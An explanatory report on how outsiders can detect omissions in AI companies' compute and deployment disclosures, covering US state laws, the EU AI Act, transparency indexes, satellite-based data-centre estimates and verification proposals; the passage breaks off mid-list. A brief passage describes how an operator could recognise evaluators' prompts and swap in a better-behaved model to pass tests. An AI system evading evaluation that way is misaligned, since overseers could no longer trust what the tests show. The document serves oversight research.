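# Detecting omissions in AI companies' disclosures of compute and deployment

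## What AI developers disclose about compute and deployment, and what counts as an omission

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, publish some information about the computing power they use and the models they run. They publish some of it by choice, but laws in the European Union and California now require more, and laws in New York and Illinois start to apply in January 2027. Researchers and officials use this information to judge how big a model is, how fast a company is expanding and whether particular safety rules apply to it. The companies keep most of the underlying records internal.

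An omission is a relevant fact that a disclosure leaves out, whether or not a rule required the company to include it. An outside researcher is someone without a job, contract or official power that gives them access to the company's records. They have to look for omissions using public documents and whatever traces the company's activity leaves elsewhere. How hard that is depends a good deal on what the company had to disclose, to whom, and in what units.

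### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the computing work or capacity used to build and run AI systems. Engineers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying 1.5 by 2.5. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and it processes each piece of text by doing arithmetic with them.

Training sets a model's weights. A common rule of thumb is that it takes six FLOP per parameter for every token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Inference means running the trained model to produce outputs, and it takes roughly two FLOP per parameter per token. Generating a 1,000-token answer with the same model takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, so 30 billion such answers use about as much compute as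 the training did.

Companies own different kinds of AI chips, so their combined capacity is measured in another unit, H100-equivalents. This is the number of H100s that would have the same total speed, the H100 being a data-center chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A company with 10,000 H100s and 20,000 chips that are half as fast has 20,000 H100-equivalents.

Converting capacity into training compute requires further assumptions. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. If 10,000 of them run for 90 days at 40% of that peak, they perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. But the same chips could have run inference during that time, or experiments that never led to a product. So it matters whether a published figure covers only the final training run, which produced the released model, or also earlier experiments and failed runs.

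Deployment means putting a model to use, whether for the public, for business customers or inside the company that built it. Internal deployment often means using the model for AI research and engineering. The American state laws define deployment more narrowly, and the difference is important.

### Who can read a disclosure, and what a false one costs

The most familiar disclosures are voluntary. A model card or system card describes a model at its release, including its purpose, how the company tested it and what risks the tests found. Companies also publish technical reports, sustainability reports and blog posts. A company that makes a false statement in one of these public documents mainly risks damage to its reputation, although general laws against deceptive business practices still apply.

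The law requires companies to publish other documents. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers of the largest models to post safety documents on their websites. A large developer that fails to post one, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. Both laws let a company put the required contents into its system card, so a single document can contain both voluntary and mandatory disclosures.

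Companies must disclose some information only to officials. Large developers must give California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, and the statute exempts these summaries from the state's public-records law. New York and Illinois have equivalent rules. In the EU, developers provide technical documentation to regulators. They risk fines for giving incorrect or misleading answers to the regulators' formal questions, but outside researchers see neither the questions nor the answers.

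Companies that sell shares to the American public must file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which publishes them online. In these filings, companies usually report items that bear on compute, such as capital spending, data-center leases and commitments to buy cloud services, in dollars rather than chips or FLOP. False statements potentially carry the most serious consequences here, because regulators can seek penalties, shareholders can sue and prosecutors can charge willful fraud. But omissions are often lawful. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the main antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5(b). A half-truth, which misleads because of what it leaves out, can violate it.

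### The American state laws

The three state laws share most of their wording. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (*California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it applies from January 1, 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois developers must file a disclosure statement from January 2027, and must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor from January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

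All three laws apply to a "frontier model", a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. The definition does not mention experiments or failed runs. The laws place heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

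When a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. The report must give the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and any other steps it took under its own safety framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires these summaries in machine-readable form, to help people verify claims about models. None of these requirements covers compute figures, chip counts, data-center capacity, user numbers or an inventory of the models in service.

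So a company can use more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model, become subject to every duty in the statute and still not disclose how much compute it used. If a company publishes a report because the law requires it, readers can infer that training took more than 10^26 FLOP, but not whether it took 1.1 × 10^26 or 5 × 10^27. Even this lower bound is uncertain, because companies also publish system cards for smaller models and need not state whether a model exceeds the threshold.

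Outsiders have a harder time when no report appears, because they would need to know the training compute to tell whether the company broke the law. California's legislature seems to have noticed this problem. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, and must consider whether parties other than the developer could verify who falls under them.

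The statute defines "deploying" a frontier model as making it available to a third party, except when this is mainly for development or evaluation. A model that only the company's own staff use is therefore not "deployed", however heavily they use it, and doesn't require a transparency report. A large developer's public safety framework must describe how it reviews a decision to use a model "extensively internally" and how it manages the risks of doing so, but need not disclose which models are in internal use or on what scale. The developer also sends summaries of internal-use risk to state officials every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, but these stay confidential.

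Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, so readers can at least tell that something has been removed. They must also keep the full text for five years.

New York's law also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, but the statement covers only business names, addresses, major owners and contact people, so it reveals little about compute or deployment. Submitting false information carries a penalty of $1,000 for each day it goes uncorrected. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, from which anyone can infer that each has trained, or begun to train, at least one model above the threshold. The office can also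 add reporting or publication requirements, so it could still require developers to disclose a compute figure. Illinois requires a similar statement. The General Assembly's engrossed bill, an earlier text than the one the governor signed, also included a similar public list and the same $1 million and $3 million penalty ceilings for other violations.

In all three states, the rule against false statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk, the company's management of that risk, and a large developer's compliance with its own framework. It does not apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An invented chip count in a press release would break the rule only if it misled people about one of those subjects.

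### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

European law comes much closer to requiring a compute figure, though not a public one. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a "general-purpose" model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks, poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. According to the text of Article 52 in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, the provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will, and must include the information that demonstrates it. Notification can therefore come before release, so the Commission may know about models that the public has never heard of. If the Commission learns of a model that nobody reported, it can still designate that model as posing systemic risk.

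Every provider of a general-purpose model must also write technical documentation. Annex XI of the Act requires it to include the computational resources used for training, such as the number of floating-point operations, along with training time and energy consumption. Regulators receive this documentation on request, according to a European Commission question-and-answer page, and companies that build on the model receive their own version. The public gets a summary of the training data, which does not cover compute.

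The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its transparency chapter contains a standard documentation form with entries for training compute and the model's distribution channels. The chapter encourages signatories to consider publishing what they document but does not require it. Most providers of the most advanced models have signed the code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). A company may therefore hold a FLOP total, prepared for the authorities to a common standard, that outside researchers have no right to see.

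These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed other parts of the Act. It did not change these dates, judging from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated November 20. The Commission's AI Office prefers what it calls technical compliance dialogues. If these fail, it can use formal powers to demand information or access to a model, order a withdrawal from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

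The European Commission sent its first formal information requests on August 29, 2026. One set, about safety and security, went to developers the Commission has not named, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published their training-content summaries and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. Omissions are easier to detect when disclosure must be public, because anyone can see that a required document is missing from a website, but nobody outside the AI Office can see that a compute entry is missing from a confidential form.

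Article 52 also obliges the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions no such list, and it is unclear whether one is public. A list would help outsiders somewhat by implying that most models on it were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, though the Commission can also designate models on other grounds.

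### What companies publish by choice

Since the laws leave compute figures out of public view, what researchers can read depends largely on what companies volunteer. The most systematic survey is an annual index by academics at Stanford, Princeton and other universities. In its latest edition Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 concern the resources behind a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use. Nine of them deal with compute:

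- compute for the final training run
- compute including research and development
- duration of the final training run
- amount and type of hardware
- the compute provider
- energy use
- carbon emissions
- water use
- the allocation of compute among internal teams

Seven companies submitted their own reports. For the other six, the team compiled reports from public sources with help from an AI agent. Two team members then scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could contest the results or add information, which raised the average score by almost ten points. A company earns a point for an adequate answer, which can include explaining that it lacks the information and naming the party that holds it. The procedure does not include checking answers against the companies' records.

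The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 40 (40.69 before rounding down), down from 58 in 2024. The drop is weaker evidence of growing secrecy than it looks, because only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were entirely new, the team deliberately made others stricter, and the set of companies changed. Two other changes are more direct evidence. The 2025 index reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74% to 30%. And the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but none of them in 2025.

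Nine of the 13 companies named their compute provider (one passage of the paper counts 14 companies, but the team scored 13). That was the only one of the nine compute indicators that Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI satisfied. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney satisfied none. Only IBM and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute for the final training run, and only they disclosed compute including research and development.

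IBM and Writer both train with relatively little compute. IBM put the total cost of its model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run, and Writer reported spending about $6 million on compute. At an assumed $2 per hour, $2 million would rent one H100 for a million hours, or about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% of peak speed. Writer's budget would buy three times as much. By this rough estimate, both models fall below even the European threshold. This fits an observation by Wan and colleagues that developers disclose the least about compute for the models that, according to estimates from the research group Epoch AI, probably used the most.

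Companies disclose more about deployment, but gaps remain. All 13 publish a change log, and nine name the main channels for accessing the model, but none gives detailed usage statistics. Six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, publish no protocol for naming and retiring versions, so customers may not know which snapshot, or fixed version, a product name refers to. The index also covers only one flagship model per company, so it leaves out models that exist only for internal use.

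### Five kinds of omission

The plainest kind of omission is silence. OpenAI and Anthropic both scored zero on the compute indicators, for o3 and Claude 4 respectively, which means that neither company adequately answered any of the nine questions. No law required them to answer publicly, so these omissions were not violations.

Readers can sometimes estimate a developer's total training compute from other details it discloses. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gave the duration of its final training run, the hardware, the provider and the internal allocation of compute, but withheld the total. A reader who knows the number and type of chips and the length of the run can approximate the total by multiplying the chips' combined maximum speed by the run's length and an estimated utilization rate.

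A figure can also be true under a narrow definition and still mislead. Meta stated that training its Llama 4 model caused 1,999 tons of carbon-dioxide-equivalent emissions by the location-based method, which reflects the local power grid, and 0 tons by the market-based method, which credits the company's purchases of clean energy. Meta published both figures. The zero alone would have been correct but would have given most readers the wrong idea. Similarly, a company that reports training compute for only the final run may describe a small part of what it spent. IBM's final pre-training run accounted for a fifth of the model's cost.

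An outdated statement was accurate when it was made. In 2024, AI21 disclosed a training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP for its flagship model at the time. Its flagship in the 2025 index is a later model, Jamba 1.6, for which it gave no figure. Anyone who applies the old figure to Jamba 1.6 will be wrong, even though AI21 misstated nothing.

A false statement is one whose content is incorrect when the company makes it. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model but publishes a total of 3 × 10^25. The published figure is wrong under any definition, and it would place the model below the American threshold when the model is actually above it.

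Under-reporting, in the strict sense, means stating a figure that is too low or a list that is too short under the disclosure's own definitions. The invented total just described qualifies, but a false figure that is too high, say to impress investors, does not. A company that discloses nothing is not under-reporting, and one that discloses only part is under-reporting only if it presents the disclosure as complete. A narrowly defined figure is not under-reporting if the company states the definition, though it may still mislead. An old figure becomes under-reporting if the true figure has since grown and the company still presents the old one as current. New York, for instance, requires developers to renew their disclosure statements whenever the contents materially change.

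A researcher can show that a company is silent about its training compute by reading everything the company has published. Showing that the company under-reported its compute requires an independent estimate of the true figure, a margin of error smaller than the gap between the estimate and the reported figure, and confidence that both figures count the same thing.

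## The main views on what outsiders can detect

Researchers and policymakers disagree about how often an outsider can meet those conditions. Few have written directly about omissions in company disclosures. Most were working on related problems, such as mapping data centers, verifying treaties between governments or putting California's law into practice, and their views on omissions follow from their positions on those problems.

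### Large projects leave traces

The most optimistic view is based on the physical size of the industry. Training and running the largest models takes hundreds of thousands of chips, which need buildings, electricity and cooling. These leave evidence in satellite photographs, building permits and utility records, even if the company doesn't disclose them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) relies most on cooling, because the equipment that keeps billions of dollars' worth of hardware from overheating is hard to hide. By combining images of that equipment with permits and hardware specifications, Epoch says it can estimate a site's capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins".

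Spending is also harder to hide at this scale. A site that draws one gigawatt uses as much electricity as about a million American homes, and Epoch puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Spending of that size will usually affect a listed company's financial filings.

Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, argued for this work in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, saying that insiders have proprietary data and most other people don't. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* database began with 13 American sites, which held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide by late 2025. By August 2026, it covered 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia.

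The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes two discrepancies detected from the air or from space. Khazna, a data-center builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman site were complete. A satellite image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August, although Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". In Memphis, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a plane showed 35. xAI began to dismantle the extra turbines after public complaints.

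This view assumes that the most advanced AI will keep needing very large facilities, that the traces come from sources the company doesn't control, and that researchers can estimate computing capacity from those traces with an error smaller than the omission they are looking for. The Federation acknowledges in its study that satellite images cannot show chips or what the chips are doing, and that smaller data centers can go unnoticed inside ordinary buildings. Epoch concedes that even a perfect analysis of a site may leave it "in the dark" about who uses the site. On this view, a company might omit a few thousand chips from a reported total without being detected, but it could not omit a whole campus for long.

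### A known building with unknown work inside

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips in a building, their type or the power they draw. Heim also helped make the most detailed case for inspection. Baker, Kulp and colleagues write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that there is a "large leap" from locating a data center to determining how its owner uses it.

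Suppose a company reports that it used a cluster of 100,000 chips to serve customers all year. Satellite images may confirm that the cluster exists and is about the right size, but they can't show whether the company used half of the chips that spring to train a model it never announced, because the cooling equipment looks the same either way.

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four checks. An inspector must confirm that the declared work happened as declared, that the models, data and code involved have the properties the rules require, that the known clusters did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden clusters. Somebody who wants to conceal a violation will exploit the weakest check, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the chance that this check catches it. Satellite images help mainly with finding hidden clusters, so a violation inside a known building can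 escape notice however good the images become.

Baker and colleagues explain in a footnote why testing a company's public products doesn't fill the gap. The tests miss every system the public can't access. A dishonest operator might recognize the tester's prompts or IP address and answer with a better-behaved model. A model's answers also may not reveal its training history.

They therefore propose six kinds of evidence that an outsider cannot collect alone:

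- security features built into the chips, which could keep a record of the chips' work
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors such as power meters, which show how much computing took place
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Baker and colleagues propose a verification system that treats satellite images and other open sources only as less robust supplements. One rule the system could check is a duty to disclose every frontier model and its training compute, so the proposal applies directly to omissions. They limit it to work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. They also say that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices it would use, whereas whistleblower programs and interviews need little preparation.

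Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful about acting soon, because physical access can often stand in for missing technology. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. The operators would keep a log of what the chips did, and the inspectors would check it and work out whether the unexplained chip-hours were enough for a violation.

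Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centers, because the supply chain for AI chips is narrow and fairly easy to monitor, while covert sites may be difficult to detect. Improvements in distributed training will also let developers spread one training run across many smaller sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and notes that hospitals, supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses can have similar steady loads. Such a data center could go unnoticed among the millions of mid-size commercial electricity customers in the United States alone.

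People can accept nearly everything Epoch says about large sites and still want inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) likens the electricity use of a data center holding hundreds of thousands of chips to that of a small city, and notes that satellites can easily detect the power lines. It still proposes collecting several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors, and housing chips in monitored facilities.

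These proposals assume an unusually capable opponent, namely a government determined to cheat on a treaty. A company facing its own regulator has fewer ways to hide what it is doing. Scher and Thiergart say many of their methods would also work for domestic rules, and they ask for research on less capable adversaries.

The domestic argument is mostly about auditors. Six companies accepted outside evaluation in a voluntary accord with the White House on September 29, 2026. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains the underlying principle that management should not be the only judge of whether its controls work. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, calls for independent oversight and enforceable standards in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*. California may be moving in the same direction.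 Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that on November 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

### Holding companies to their own words

Under California's existing law, SB 53, the company instead supplies the standard that others use to judge it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned, described its principles as "trust but verify". Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and 11 co-authors developed the idea for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in *Trust but Verify* (2026). They argue that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to fix detailed rules now, but that waiting could expose the public to serious risks. Companies have much of the relevant expertise. So the law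 trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and has government bodies verify what they say.

Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that the statute lets a large developer choose the standards and methods in its safety framework but requires it to follow them. If the developer changes the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It must also give staff an anonymous channel for reporting problems, and it may not retaliate against employees with safety responsibilities who report serious dangers to the authorities.

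Under this approach, an outsider may not need to measure anything. Suppose a company promises in its published framework to assess a new model's risks before any extensive internal use. An employee who knows that a research team relied on the model for two months before the assessment can identify the breach by comparing the two dates. A reporter or the attorney general's office, once told the dates, can check them against the framework. Without the written promise, the company's conduct might be unwise, but it would not be a breach.

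Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability that others can monitor and enforce. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The Carnegie report also calls SB 53 a first step and says California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

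The approach depends on companies making commitments specific enough to break, somebody noticing and reporting the breach, and an agency having the skill and will to act. It covers compute only where a company has made a commitment about compute or lawmakers add a duty that covers it.

### The costs of publishing more

Others think that additional public detail can do more harm than good. This view has had considerable political success. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 records that lawmakers removed a requirement that independent audits begin in 2030 "to address opposition concerns". According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, companies often publish their safety protocols in redacted form. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the White House will not publish the framework under which officials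 examine new models before release, a decision De Mooy opposes.

The reasons for this view are scattered across sources, and some of the clearest statements of them come from people who want more verification. Baker and colleagues warn that full declarations of compute use would contain model weights and algorithms, the most valuable things an AI company owns. Even a single total for a model's training compute might help a competitor, because anyone who also knows how well the model performs can judge how efficient its developer's methods are and whether they are worth trying to copy or steal.

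Lists of data centers are less sensitive. Baker and colleagues mention that an enemy could in theory use one to choose military targets, but that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar risk. Export controls offer a precedent for partial secrecy. De Mooy recounts that for decades the American government published the technical thresholds that determined which products needed review but kept its assessment methods classified.

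The public may also misread the figures. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that DeepSeek's 2025 models fell below the American compute threshold, although US government tests found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Readers who judged risk by training compute would have wrongly ranked DeepSeek's models as less vulnerable to hijacking. Publishing figures can also put a company at a disadvantage to competitors that publish none, because critics and litigants can challenge each figure.

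People who hold this view can still favor strict checks. Baker and colleagues want inspection technology that would show an inspector whether a company had complied and reveal almost nothing else. Officials or auditors could then verify a great deal, but outside researchers would see little of it.

### Three disclosure fallacies

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, also criticize disclosure rules, but they want transparency and doubt that the current rules deliver it. They studied rules on training data, chiefly AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to post summaries of their datasets. They identify three fallacies, each a failure to notice a gap.

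The specification gap is the difference between a rule's goal and the information the rule requires. AB 2013 requires developers to state whether their datasets include personal information. But people who want to know whether a model was trained on their own data need a way to ask about a particular document, and no current policy gives them one. Compute has a similar gap, because the state laws don't require companies to publish the compute figure that determines whether a model is covered.

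The enforcement gap is the gap between a legal duty to disclose and a true disclosure. Shen and colleagues illustrate it with the nutrition label, which advocates of AI transparency often cite as a model. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture both later stopped using random sampling to check labels, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AB 2013 doesn't assign enforcement to any agency, and the general consumer law that probably applies sets a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation.

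Shen and colleagues separate two questions about accuracy: whether the developer used the data it disclosed, and whether it disclosed all the data it used. The second is very difficult to answer for anyone who doesn't already know what to look for. Baker and colleagues draw a similar distinction between declared and undeclared computing. Outsiders can test what a developer lists, but if something is missing, the list doesn't show them where to search for it.

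Accurate information may not change anyone's behavior, a problem called the impact gap. American home buyers face 50 different disclosure forms, which overwhelm them without curbing predatory lending. After a law required food companies to declare sesame, companies reported it as an ingredient more often, because over-reporting it is less risky than under-reporting it. Readers who dislike what they learn about one AI developer may also have no alternative if every developer does the same thing.

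Shen and colleagues propose fairly practical remedies. They want lawmakers to give each disclosure a clear purpose and a standard format, put one adequately funded agency in charge, and avoid demanding information that nobody can verify. They would also direct disclosures at journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can interpret them for everyone else. That would give outside researchers a central role, provided they can tell when a disclosure is incomplete.

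### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement turns on questions of fact:

1. How close can outsiders come to a company's total computing capacity, and how much capacity sits in places they never find? Epoch expects narrow margins at large sites. *How to Catch a GPU* suggests that small ones could disappear among ordinary electricity customers.
2. Can outsiders estimate the compute behind a single model well enough to tell which side of a legal threshold it falls on?
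3. When a company publishes a model's weights, do they contain evidence of hardware that the company didn't mention? If so, some traces of training would survive outside the data center.
4. Can outsiders work out which models a company offers to the public, and notice when it replaces one without saying so? Baker and colleagues think that a dishonest company might be able to fool such tests, though they also think recognizing a test may be difficult.
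5. Can anyone without inside access detect heavy internal use of a model? Supporters of inspection doubt it. The "trust but verify" approach relies partly on employees to report it.
6. When an outside estimate and a company's figure disagree, how often is the company's figure the wrong one? The alternatives include an error in the estimate and a difference in definitions, as may have happened with Khazna's steel.
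7. Which further data would let researchers settle these questions, and could companies release them without exposing trade secrets or weakening security?
8. Do lawsuits and the threat of losing access to a company's models deter researchers from looking, and do existing protections help?

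## Can outsiders measure a company's total computing capacity?

Outsiders have to estimate a company's total computing capacity because they can't count the chips in its data centers. They can find the buildings and work out how many chips each one holds, or start from the number of chips that manufacturers have sold and work out who has them. Epoch AI does both and publishes its methods and many of its error estimates, so readers can judge how large an omission must be for each approach to reveal it.

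### From a satellite image to a number of chips

Outsiders first have to find a company's data centers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-center database lists news stories, company announcements, social media posts and other databases as the usual leads. Researchers find some sites by accident. They came across Amazon and Microsoft buildings while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. Cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish a data center from an equally large warehouse. The main error at this stage is missing a site altogether, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the many sites below 100 megawatts (MW)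 could add up to significant compute.

Researchers next date the construction, using free and frequent images from the European satellite Sentinel-2. Each pixel covers ten meters on a side, which is too coarse to show a fan but fine enough to show when a builder cleared the land or finished a roof. Nobody can see a data center switch on, so researchers infer the opening date from how complete the site looks, and their estimate can be uncertain by several months.

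To estimate power, they buy images with a resolution of 30 centimeters or better and identify the type of cooling equipment, the number of units and the number and size of the fans. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, which the cooling equipment has to remove. Epoch fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and the model converts the visible features into a cooling capacity per unit. The calculation is then:

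IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity the computing equipment can draw. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

The true cooling capacity could in theory be double or half the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. Its estimates were almost exact in the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, and elsewhere they fell between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as a power estimate based on a known number of chips. It expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Epoch had already tuned the model using the reference data, which makes these comparisons a weaker test of its accuracy.

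Mistaking one kind of equipment for another causes larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch's researchers first took air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW). They caught the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. The cooling model doesn't work at all for the standard Amazon data center, which can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans on the outside.

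Outsiders can use generator permits to check a data center's power capacity. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American operators normally need an air-quality permit, and the paperwork lists the number and size of the generators. Operators often install enough backup power for the whole site, but the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less than that. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources whose figures for total power per building ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW.

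The last step is to divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment. For Nvidia chips, Epoch adds 14% for equipment outside the servers, with a 90% range of zero to 35%. It is harder to determine which chips the building contains. If the company hasn't disclosed this, researchers assume they are whatever chips the owner was acquiring about three months before the building opened.

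### A worked example in Omaha

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry updated on September 3, 2026, describes three working buildings in Nebraska with 237 MW of IT power and about 199,000 H100-equivalents. It draws on five high-resolution images and a draft air permit. Google fills its data centers largely with chips of its own design, called TPUs, and the entry assumes a newer mix in each building:

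| Building | Opened | IT power | Capacity added (H100-equivalents) | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | about 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | about 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 | about 1,400 |

Building 3 draws the same power as Building 1 but is estimated to have almost three times as much compute, entirely because of the assumption about which chips it uses. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, one TPU v7, a recent model, equals about 2.3 H100s. Building 3's 111,000 H100-equivalents would therefore be about 48,000 TPU v7s, each using about 1,600 watts including its share of the other equipment. TPU v7s are a reasonable guess for a Google building that opened in mid-2026, but no image shows the chips.

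Suppose first that only the power estimate is wrong, by up to a factor of 1.4 in either direction. The true figure would then be between 169 and 332 MW, or 142,000 to 279,000 H100-equivalents. The three buildings have similar equipment, so an error in one building's estimate would probably recur in the others instead of averaging out.

If Google filled Building 3 with the same mix of chips as Building 2, the total drops to 136,000 H100-equivalents, even if the power estimate is right. If that estimate is also too high by a factor of 1.4, the total drops to 97,000, about half the published figure. The total also depends on when the building opened. Epoch's researchers put the date at June 30 because an image from mid-May showed only minor work remaining. If the building was still closed in September, the site had 88,000 H100-equivalents.

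Outsiders can measure a building's cooling capacity correctly and still be unsure how much power its computers use. For one Omaha building, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to almost exactly the same capacity. Yet the Omaha entry gives each building only 79 MW of IT power, well under half of that. Spare cooling capacity might explain some of the gap, but the gap is far larger than the usual allowance for overhead.

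The entry lists Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, as the site's user but marks this as speculative. Google also rents chips to other companies, so the number of chips in Omaha doesn't show how many DeepMind has.

### How much of the world's capacity researchers have found

A company's total is the sum of all its sites, including those that nobody outside has noticed. Epoch AI's database now covers 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power. Epoch estimates that these sites held 46% of the world's working AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. By the same interval, sites missing from the database held between 21% and 70%.

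An earlier estimate, that a public dataset covered only 10–20% of capacity, came from Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They compiled about 500 systems from the years 2019 to 2025, mostly from company announcements, existing lists and reports about AI models. They included a system only if it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer when it started up. To find out how much they had missed, they made four comparisons with outside figures:

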